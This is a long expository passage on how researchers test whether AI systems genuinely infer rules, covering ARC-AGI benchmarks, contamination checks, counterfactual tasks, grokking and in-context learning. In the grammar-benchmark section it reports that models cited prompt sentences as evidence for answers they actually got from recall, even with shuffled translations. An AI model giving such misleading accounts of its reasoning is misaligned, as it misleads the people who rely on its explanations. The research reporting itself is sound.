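When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By the end of the year, several models scored close to 100%, but their scores depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. The table gives some of the main results.

| Model | When ARC Prize reported the score | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
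|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard set-up, although GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% with the set-up that preserves reasoning. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model without naming the set-up. Its score of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 is presumably with reasoning preserved, since the model's standard score was 16 points lower.

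OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the set-up also deleted the oldest part, so the model began to lose its observations too.

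OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, in which the model continues from a summary of the earlier record. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. With the new set-up, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official set-up. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

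Memory matters in any test where the learner chooses its own examples, because each choice should depend on what earlier ones have ruled out. A learner that has forgotten its rejected guesses may test them again. If it remembers its last choice but not the reason for it, it can't easily tell which rule the result counts against. Wason's participants, by contrast, could remember their thinking and had also written down their reasons.

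According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without settings specific to one company keeps comparisons fair. Early trials also gave it reason to be wary of special software. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a version of one game without help and 97.1% with software that researchers had built for a few of the public games. On another game, it scored zero both with and without that software. The improvement on the first game therefore depended largely on what the researchers knew about the games.

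That objection is weaker for a set-up that preserves the model's reasoning, because it doesn't give the model any advice about the games. ARC Prize now reports scores for both this kind of set-up and the standard one. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard version carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, while the *Provider Adapter* preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. The standard score partly measures how well a model writes notes for itself. That may be worth knowing, but it makes a low standard score weaker evidence that the model can't work out the rules.

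The results for GPT-6 Astra also suggest that the adapter does more than preserve private reasoning. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's standard score rises from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scores at least 98.4% at every setting from medium up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none. At that setting there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

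The article also criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different set-ups. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, both obtained with the standard set-up. This is still a very large improvement in less than two months, and the new model must account for most of it.

Other systems have since handled memory differently. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first prize for a paper in the 2026 competition with a method that keeps a record of everything the model has seen and done, and lets the model search it with code. Tufa Labs won the separate competition for ARC-AGI-3 systems, which have to run offline, with a score of 72.56%. That competition's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

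A model can be good at finding rules from examples that someone else has chosen and still do badly at these games. ARC Prize lists an October 2026 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 94.5% on the original ARC puzzles but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0% and 2.82%. The games also require planning and a long memory, and the scoring heavily penalizes wasted moves, so poor choices of what to try are only one possible reason for the gap.

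### Rules written during play

The records of GPT-6 Astra's games give a better idea of how it succeeded. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking the game and planning its moves. To take an invented example, if a key moves a block until it meets a wall, a player could write that as one short rule and use it to predict the result from any position. Remembering individual moves would be much less useful, since most positions on later levels are new.

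This is good evidence that Astra formed general rules, but the notes alone don't establish that it used them to choose its moves. As with any stated rule, a tester could check this at a position where a plausible rival rule predicts a different outcome. Astra's success on later levels also suggests that it formed general rules, because those levels require it to combine what it has learned.

ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A player can save actions by choosing informative experiments, or by guessing the rules correctly at the start and hardly experimenting. The games rely on basic ideas that most people share, so a learner with a similar inductive bias may often guess well. To separate the two abilities, a designer could include games in which the most natural first guess about the rules is wrong. A learner that relied on guessing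 well would waste many moves on these games, while one that looked for evidence against its guess should recover quickly.

Some developers require their agents to check the rules they infer. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes its current understanding of a game as a Python program. The agent runs the program on every move it has made so far and corrects it if the predictions differ from what happened. It also simplifies the program, as a practical substitute for preferring the rule with the shortest description, and uses it to plan before making another move.

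Checking a rule against recorded moves uses no actions, so the agent can reject many wrong rules without lowering its score. But more than one rule may fit the recorded moves. Simplifying the rules helps the agent choose between them, but to find out which is wrong, it has to try a new move for which they predict different results. Because the games' mechanics involve no chance, one failed prediction is enough to reject a rule.

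ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Rodionov's agent at 99.0% on the public games. Another system, Retrodict, which requires each proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent makes another move, scored 99.9%. The developers reported these scores themselves. The public games are easier than the private ones and anyone can study them in advance, so the scores don't show how well the method would work on games its developers had never seen.

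## Ruling out recall and clues in the format

A model given three examples in a prompt may not need to work out a rule from them. Its training data may have included the same puzzle with its answer, hundreds of puzzles of the same kind, or other files in the same format, and any of these can help it answer. *Contamination* is the presence of test tasks, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Familiarity with a whole type of task is harder to detect than contamination and can affect a score just as much.

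### Skill, prior knowledge and experience

François Chollet gave this problem a general form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced ARC. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He instead defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, taking account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far it had to generalise from that experience. For a single task, the idea is roughly

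efficiency ≈ skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Chollet's full formula averages over tasks and possible courses of training, and it measures these quantities by the length of programs. The generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution's length that someone would still have to find if they already had the shortest program that handles the training cases. If that program also solves the test, the difficulty is zero and solving the test earns no credit. No program can compute these lengths in general, so the formula is more useful as a list of things to control than as a score to calculate.

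Under this definition, a tester has to find out what a system knew and had practised, as well as how well it did. For a language model, we can count training as experience if the learner is the untrained network, or as prior knowledge if the learner is the finished model. Either way, it goes in the denominator. The tester also has to consider what the developers knew, since someone who has seen the test tasks can build answers or useful hints into the system. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) uses Chollet's term *developer-aware generalisation* for success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have prepared for.

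ARC relies on ideas from early childhood, which limits the knowledge a solver needs, but a solver may know much more than that. Testers also don't always care about efficiency. A company that wants a program to sort invoices may reasonably care only about how well it sorts them.

### Four checks

The most direct check is to use tasks that the model can't have seen. ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 successor to ARC, has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, explain that the private set is for final competition scoring. The other is only semi-private, because testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to the company that runs it, so they could leak. A tester can also create new tasks and compare the model's scores on them with its scores on older, public ones. If the new tasks are no harder, a large drop suggests that the model had seen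 the old ones, as may have happened with ConceptARC. However, even a hidden puzzle can be of a type that is very familiar to the model.

Testers can also change the symbols while keeping the structure of the task. If a model has learned the rule, replacing the digits or words should make little difference, as long as it can read the new symbols as easily. Testers can check this by asking the model to copy an input or count the objects in it. If it can't do so reliably, its trouble reading the input would lower its score even if it had found the rule.

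The tester can then remove the examples. If a model still gives the right answers, they must have come from something else, such as memory, the wording of the question or a lucky guess. A smaller change is to keep the same inputs and outputs but pair them wrongly. The prompt's length and vocabulary stay the same, so any drop in the score comes from losing the correct pairings.

The tester can also ask the model where the task comes from, preferably in a separate conversation so the question doesn't affect its answers to the task. A correct reply shows that the model could have used its memory of the source. An incorrect reply is less informative, because a model may know a kind of task well without being able to name it.

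### Changing a familiar convention

In 2023 and 2024, several researchers used *counterfactual tasks*, which change a convention that a model knows well. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 and other models add in base 9, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and predict the output of programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one. The models often did better than chance, but clearly worse than on the ordinary versions. The researchers also asked simple questions to check whether the models had understood the changed conditions.

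In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that even the content of an answer could affect a model's accuracy. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding steps were the same.

These tests mostly gave the model the rule and measured how well it applied it. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) instead used letter puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule, such as "If 'abc' becomes 'abd', what should 'ijk' become?" When they put the alphabet in a new order, people still did well, but the GPT models they tested did much worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles if it could write and run code. They argued that the model's trouble counting along an unfamiliar alphabet had hidden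 its ability to find the rule.

Newer models can still be sensitive to the symbols, as GPT-5.2 was when punctuation marks replaced the digits in ARC grids. Changing the symbols is more complicated when the test uses a real language, because a model may recognise the language from very small clues.

### Inferring the grammar of an unnamed language

*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (Zhang, Aycock and Miyao, 2026) uses all of these checks except hidden tasks. The researchers gave models translated sentences from an unnamed language and asked about one feature of its grammar. In Hausa, for instance, "three months" is *watanni uku*, literally "months three". A model that sees enough phrases like this should be able to work out that numerals follow nouns. The correct answers came from Grambank, a database in which linguists have recorded the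 grammatical features of 2,467 languages.

The main test covered 195 languages and 22 features that a sample of sentences could plausibly reveal, for a total of 4,084 questions. Always choosing the most common answer in Grambank would be right 60.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 82.6% when given only the language's name, and sentences raised this by no more than about a point. Two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, scored almost six points higher with 128 sentence pairs than with the name alone.

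That gain could have come from studying the sentences or from recognising the language. From only 16 pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna named 80% of the languages correctly, Gemma 66% and Qwen 59%. To make recognition harder, Zhang and colleagues enciphered the text of 127 languages written in the Latin alphabet. Swapping letters within each language's own alphabet was not enough, because 87% of the Latin-script languages have a unique set of special characters. The letters ą, ć, ę and ł together suggest Polish, for example, even when they appear in the wrong places. The final cipher replaced base letters and accents separately, using a pool shared by all the languages. It also replaced vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants, so that the text still looked like a language. With 16 enciphered pairs, Gemma named none of the languages correctly, Qwen 0.8% and GPT-5.6 Luna 3.9%.

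The next table shows how changes to the sentences affected accuracy, in percentage points. The last two rows use 128 pairs.

| Change | Readable: Gemma | Readable: Qwen | Enciphered: Gemma | Enciphered: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase from 16 to 128 pairs | +1.8 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +2.3 |
| Remove the English translations | 0.6 or less either way | 0.6 or less either way | −4.3 | −3.5 |
| Shuffle the translations | 0.6 or less either way | 0.6 or less either way | −5.3 | −6.1 |

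With readable text, the translations hardly mattered, even though a learner who didn't know the language would need them. The sentences seem mainly to have helped the models recall what they had already learned. Recognising the language by name may not explain the whole gain, since Gemma gained slightly more on languages it could not name (7.1 points) than on those it could (5.3). It may have recognised a related language or the region, or learned something from the sentences.

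The models' explanations were misleading, because a model can cite examples as evidence for an answer that it got in another way. When the translations were shuffled, 80% to 94% of responses, depending on the model, still quoted at least one sentence from the prompt. Gemma answered one question about plurals correctly while claiming that two words from a recipe meant "issues", because the recipe was next to an English sentence with that word. GPT-5.6 Luna pointed out the mismatch in only 0.2% of responses and Gemma in 3.5%. Qwen did so in 33%, but its accuracy was no lower than with the correct translations.

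With enciphered text, the translations helped. To test whether the models were using them to work out the grammar, the researchers replaced English with 14 other languages. If the models were doing this, it shouldn't matter much whether the unknown language and the language of the translations had similar grammar. But the translations helped when the two languages shared the feature and did harm when they didn't. When the translations were in Japanese, which puts the verb last, Gemma wrongly classified 74% of the languages that don't put the verb last as verb-final, compared with 15% without translations.

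The models apparently assumed that the unknown language works like the known one. With the enciphered Hausa phrase, for example, Qwen matched "three months" to the two Hausa words in order, took the first word to mean "three", and concluded that Hausa uses the English order. English has the same value as the unknown language on 62% of the questions, so this assumption often gives the right answer. Only the other 38% can distinguish a model that relies on it from one that has found the correct rule. Across all the known languages, adding translations made Gemma 20 points more likely to give the known language's value, and Qwen 14 points, but neither became more likely to give the correct one.

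The final test used 24 languages that none of the three models could reliably identify, and covered every feature Grambank records for them. Always giving the most common answer would score 74.8%, and neither Gemma nor Qwen scored higher, however many sentences they were given. On the 952 questions where the most common answer was wrong, adding 16 pairs lowered Gemma's accuracy from 41.0% to 36.7% and Qwen's from 46.6% to 35.5%.

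Some of these failures may have occurred because the sentences, which came from general collections, contained no evidence about some of the features. The researchers plan to have linguists mark which features a sample reveals, which would give a fairer upper limit on performance. Missing evidence can't explain the effect of changing the translations, however, because the sentences in the unknown language stayed the same. The most detailed results are for two fairly small open-weight models, and stronger models may rely less on these shortcuts.

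### The record on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC is meant to prevent recall by giving every puzzle its own rule and keeping some puzzles hidden. The original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Progress was slow until 2024, when ARC Prize launched a larger competition and reported scores of 39% in June and above 40% in July. By the end of the year, the best competition entry had reached 55.5%. In December, o3-preview, an early version of an OpenAI reasoning model, scored above 75%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Vahdati and colleagues put its cost at about $4,500 per puzzle.

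The designers of ARC-AGI-1 wanted a harder version partly because most of its puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning, and a program with enough computing power can solve many of them by trying combinations of simple operations. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles need more steps and their rules depend on context. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle, though the average person solved only 60% of those they tried.

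| Date | Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Best competition entry | 55.5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3-preview | over 75% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | – | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | – | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96% | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
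| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | – | 91.25% |

The competition entries and the commercial models worked under different conditions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* requires entries to run without internet access and within a limit on computing power, and it requires entrants to publish their code. ARC Prize (2025) put the winner's cost at $0.20 per puzzle. Entries may give two answers for each test grid, so a solver with two candidate rules can submit one answer from each and get full credit if either answer is right.

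The 2026 results came out on December 4. Faisal reports that three other teams also scored above 85% on the private set, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also states that Chen's score came from the hidden puzzles. The program ran offline on private puzzles, so it is very unlikely to have stored the answers. This does not rule out familiarity with this kind of puzzle, because competitors had been able to study the public ones for years.

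Early in 2026, Vahdati and colleagues described a "performance cliff" between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, with scores typically two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2, whatever the method. The best models no longer show it, but weaker models with the same ARC-AGI-1 score can still differ widely on ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's results, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but Kimi K3 scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1%. Kimi K3 might have had more practice on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1, or it might be worse at combining several steps. The scores alone don't distinguish these explanations.

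Ten entries on the same list score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Those models may all be failing on the same one or two puzzles. If they also give the same wrong answers, the designers should check whether the demonstrations fit another reasonable rule.

### Overfitting to a kind of puzzle

*Overfitting* usually means that a model has learned its training examples in too much detail and does badly on new ones. A private test set detects this, but in their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues describe a form that it misses. If the private puzzles are very similar to the public ones, a model trained on enough public material can do well on the private set without being equally good at unfamiliar problems.

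Their evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented the grids as rows of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. But in its reasoning, the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", which is how ARC displays them. If it had matched the digits to ARC's ten colours at random, it would have got both right one time in 90. The model had almost certainly learned about ARC in training and recognised the format, although this doesn't show that it had seen the test puzzles.

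Practice with similar puzzles can help even if none of them reappears. Suppose a solver starts with about a million possible rules and learns from practice that designers nearly always use one of a thousand. Picking one rule out of a million takes 20 yes-or-no answers, but picking one out of a thousand takes only 10, so practice halves the information the solver needs from the demonstrations. The solver may still use the demonstrations to find the rule, but its success depends on the designers continuing to choose rules of the same kind.

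This is a serious problem if the score is meant to show how quickly the model would learn something unfamiliar, but it hardly matters if the model's job is to solve more ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or how much it had raised the scores. They also argued that AI systems' reasoning remained tied to what the systems already knew. The high scores on ARC-AGI-3 later in 2026 make familiarity with static grids a less convincing explanation for everything these models can do.

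### Searching for a program

Some solvers look for an explicit program that turns each demonstration's input into its output, then run it on the test grid. A language model can write the candidate programs. The company Poetiq built software that has a model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, corrects errors and combines the results of several attempts. On ARC-AGI-2, this software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

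Program search can also work without a neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, which repeatedly modifies simple programs and favours those that describe the demonstrations most briefly. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, costing $0.000035. Combined with NVARC, the 2025 winner, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so the two methods seem to solve somewhat different puzzles.

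This kind of solver most clearly finds a rule, because the program it produces is a rule. A tester can run the program on inputs where rival rules give different outputs or, in AlexNot's case, read it. But the program may be the wrong rule even though it fits all the demonstrations. If one in 100,000 wrong programs fits them by chance, a search through a million programs will find about ten. Preferring short programs helps only if the programming language makes the intended rule short. In AlexNot, people chose the basic operations and wrote the pattern detectors that guide the search, so they deserve some of the credit for finding the rule.

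### Predicting the grid directly

A solver can also produce the output grid without first writing a program. Most tests of commercial language models allow this, though the model may reason at length before it answers. Chollet and colleagues suggest thinking of this reasoning as a program written in ordinary language. The reasoning isn't always concise. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (short pieces of text) to reach the answer, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

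The argument for counting a correct grid as rule-finding is that the puzzles are new and the whole grid has to be right. A random guess would almost never succeed, so the solver must have used some regularity in the demonstrations. Some regularities are also easier to see than to code, so a solver that had to write a program might miss them.

However, this method doesn't require the solver to use the same procedure on the demonstrations and the test grid. The solver might copy the most similar demonstration and adjust a few cells. Even when a model states a rule, it may not be the intended one, as the ConceptARC answers showed. A tester can get better evidence by withholding one demonstration's output and asking the model to produce it from the other demonstrations. Repeating this for each demonstration gives extra tests, though the model has one fewer example to learn from in each. Giving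 the model several new test grids for the same puzzle avoids that drawback.

### Training on each puzzle

NVARC combined extensive earlier training with test-time training on each puzzle's demonstrations. NVIDIA, whose researchers built it, says it used a language model with 4 billion parameters. Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24%. Although NVARC may have trained on only a few demonstrations of a given rule, it had already trained on a vast number for similar rules.

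Much smaller networks make it easier to know what the learner has seen. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and starts each puzzle with random weights. It trains on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Because it has no earlier training to recall, these scores are unusually good evidence of learning from few examples. In Chollet's terms, it has almost no experience but has some prior knowledge, because its designers built some of the symmetries of grids into the network.

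Even a network this small could store the demonstrations. Three pairs of 10×10 grids contain 600 cells, far fewer than the network's 76,000 weights. CompressARC discourages this by penalising long descriptions of the puzzle, which favours a short rule that produces many cells over a list of every cell. Its success on new test grids shows that it has often found something more general than such a list.

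Another approach is to train one network on many puzzles and give each puzzle its own learned code. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the demonstrations from both the training and the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. For each puzzle, the network learned an *embedding*, a list of numbers that it adds to its representation of every grid in that puzzle. The puzzles share all the other weights. The network solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a larger model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026.

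The code might specify which transformation the shared network carries out, as the name of a rule would. That would be a good reason to say the network had found the rule, even though nobody can read the code. But the shared weights also train on the demonstrations, so the code might only help the network retrieve stored grids. The code might also combine several features of the puzzle that no person would describe as one rule.

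A tester could check this by giving the network one puzzle's code with an input grid from another. Suppose the first puzzle's rule is to reflect the grid and the second's is to recolour the largest object. If the network reflects grids from the second puzzle when given the first code, the code probably represents reflection in a form that the network can use on other puzzles. If the network still recolours the largest object, it must be identifying the puzzle from the grid and largely ignoring the code.

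## What training leaves inside a model

Developers can test a network by changing something inside it, for example by giving it one puzzle's code with another puzzle's grid. They can run many such tests because they can see the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. They can also save copies of the network during training and see how it changed. This evidence is most useful when two rules give the same outputs on every input a tester can try.

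### Networks that fit random labels

A network can score perfectly on its training examples even when there is no rule to find, so a perfect score is no evidence that it has found one. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training. They then gave every training photograph a random label and trained the networks again with the same settings. The table shows results without added measures against overfitting.

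| Network | Test score after training on true labels | Training score on random labels | Test score after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Random labels took only slightly longer to learn than true ones. Networks could even fit labels attached to pictures of pure noise.

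This makes the earlier Occam bound useless. If a network can produce any labelling of 50,000 photographs, its hypothesis space contains at least 10^50,000 rules. To guarantee an error rate below 10%, the bound would then require more than a million examples. Yet Inception labelled most new photographs correctly after training on 50,000. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle similarly, saying that the learning algorithm generalises well although the set of models it can produce is not simple. The useful bias must therefore lie in which of the many fitting rules training tends to find. This bias also differs between networks, since all four had perfect training scores on the true labels but very different test scores.

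A network can store examples and also find a pattern. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and their test scores fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. When a moderate share was random, the networks had learned something general about the photographs and had also stored the exceptions.

### From stored answers to a general method

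In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that a network can memorise its training examples and then, after much more training on the same examples, start to answer new ones correctly. This is called *grokking*. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside a small transformer when it groks.

Their task was addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 is 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers used *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a network tends to keep only the weights that help it.

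| Passes through the training pairs | Score on training pairs | Score on unseen pairs | What changes inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Rises to 100% | Low | The network stores answers |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays at 100% | Low | A general method develops alongside the stored answers |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays at 100% | Rises to nearly 100% | Weight decay removes the stored answers |

The general method represents each number as a point on a circle. The angle for a number a is 2πka/113, where the whole number k sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. The network combines the points for a and b using the formula

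cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching formula for sines. That gives it the cosine and sine of the two angles added together. It then scores every possible answer c with

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single circle gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. If k is 14, an answer that is 8 too high is 1/113 of a turn away from the correct one and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the one that is 8 too high about 1.4.

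Once the researchers knew which five frequencies the final network used, they removed those frequencies from the outputs of copies saved earlier in training and measured how well each copy still did on the training pairs. During the second phase, removing them hurt performance more and more. The network was already relying on the circles for pairs it had previously memorised, although its ordinary scores were not improving.

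Both methods fit the training pairs perfectly, but the circle method can do so with smaller weights because it reuses the same few circles for every pair instead of storing each answer. Weight decay therefore favours it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly describes the network as combining a memorising part and a generalising part. Nanda and colleagues did not see grokking on this task without weight decay or similar regularisation. When they gave the network enough training pairs, it learned without the long delay.

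*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same kind of trigonometric structure in a network that produces images of the answers. So the method is not limited to one small transformer, though networks also learn other methods.

### Two ways of adding on a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues compared two transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary *attention*, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input contributes. In the other, the researchers fixed the attention so that both numbers always contributed equally. Both learned to add perfectly and represented the numbers as points on circles.

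The network with ordinary attention used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the *clock*. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Adding the angles gives 390 degrees, or one full turn plus 30 degrees, which is the position of 1.

The other network used a method called the *pizza*. It finds the point inside the circle halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point lies on a line that runs from midway between 12 and 1 to midway between 6 and 7. Other pairs that add up to 1, such as 11 and 2 or 5 and 8, have halfway points on the same line. Each answer has its own line, so the network can identify the answer by finding the line nearest the point, like checking which slice of a pizza the point is in.

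This method has a weakness that the clock lacks. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, where all the lines meet, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The pizza network compensates by using several circles. When the researchers left it with only one circle, it was right on 32.8% of pairs, compared with 91.4% with three.

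The two networks give the same final answers, but the scores behind them differ. In the pizza network, the score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle. After the researchers isolated each of its three main circles, a formula for the pizza method accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores. The clock formula still accounted for about 75%, so a good fit to one proposed method can be misleading if nobody has compared it with the fit of another.

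Zhong and colleagues then trained many more networks and found that those with stronger attention tended to use the clock algorithm, while wider ones tended to use the pizza algorithm. Many networks used neither. Among single-layer transformers that got every held-out pair right, 34% represented the numbers in circles, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues did not work out in detail how the others added.

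All of these networks have identified addition by output, in the first section's terms, but they have not all learned the same procedure. A computer can check all 3,481 sums. Unlike quus and addition, which differ on some sums, the clock and the pizza always give the same answers unless someone interferes with the network, for instance by compressing it.

### Recalling known tasks and solving new ones

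Whether a network can learn an unfamiliar rule from its prompt depends on how varied its training tasks were. Allan Raventós and colleagues showed this in 2023 with transformers that learned to predict numbers from examples in a prompt. Within each prompt, one set of hidden weights turned inputs into outputs, with some noise added. The researchers varied how many different sets of weights they used in training.

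In a simplified version, the only hidden number is the slope of a line. Suppose that every training prompt used either y = 2x or y = 5x, and the test prompt contains 1→3 and 2→6. A network that only recalls tasks from training will treat the examples as noisy cases of y = 2x, the closer of the two, and will answer about 8 for an input of 4. A network that has learned to fit lines will answer about 12. Both networks do well on prompts like those in training, so only a new slope distinguishes them.

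Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on few tasks behaved like the first kind, and networks trained on enough tasks behaved like the second. The number of prompts can be the same in both cases. Training on more prompts from the same few tasks does little to make a network learn a general method.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) examines this in three settings: drawing balls from urns, fitting lines and sorting items into classes. It compares networks with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the current task is one of those seen in training, and the generalising predictor assumes that it could be any task from the wider range that the training tasks came from. The paper explains which strategy a network ends up using by a trade-off between fit and complexity. The memorising strategy fits the training prompts better because their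 tasks are all ones seen in training, but its description gets longer with each additional training task.

Suppose, for illustration, that the general method takes 5,000 bits to describe and each remembered task takes 50. With 20 tasks, remembering them takes only 1,000 bits, so it is simpler than the general method and also fits better. With 1,000 tasks, remembering takes 50,000 bits, which is 45,000 more than the general method. If it saves half a bit on each training prompt, it needs 90,000 prompts to make up the difference. The saving per prompt also shrinks as tasks are added, because a long list of tasks is nearly as broad as the full range.

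This could explain why the transformers trained on random processes, described earlier, sometimes approached a general method and then moved towards memorising. Grokking goes in the opposite direction because both methods eventually get every training sum right, so only the resources each method needs matter. In the prompt-learning tasks, memorising fits better, and with enough training that can outweigh the resources it needs.

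The two predictors describe what a network does, so a close match with the memorising predictor does not establish that the network contains a list of tasks. Similarly, a match with the sums did not establish that a network used the clock.

### A network trained on planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force that also applies to falling objects and tides:

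F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For a single planet going round a sun, both descriptions predict the same positions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems it had not seen. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

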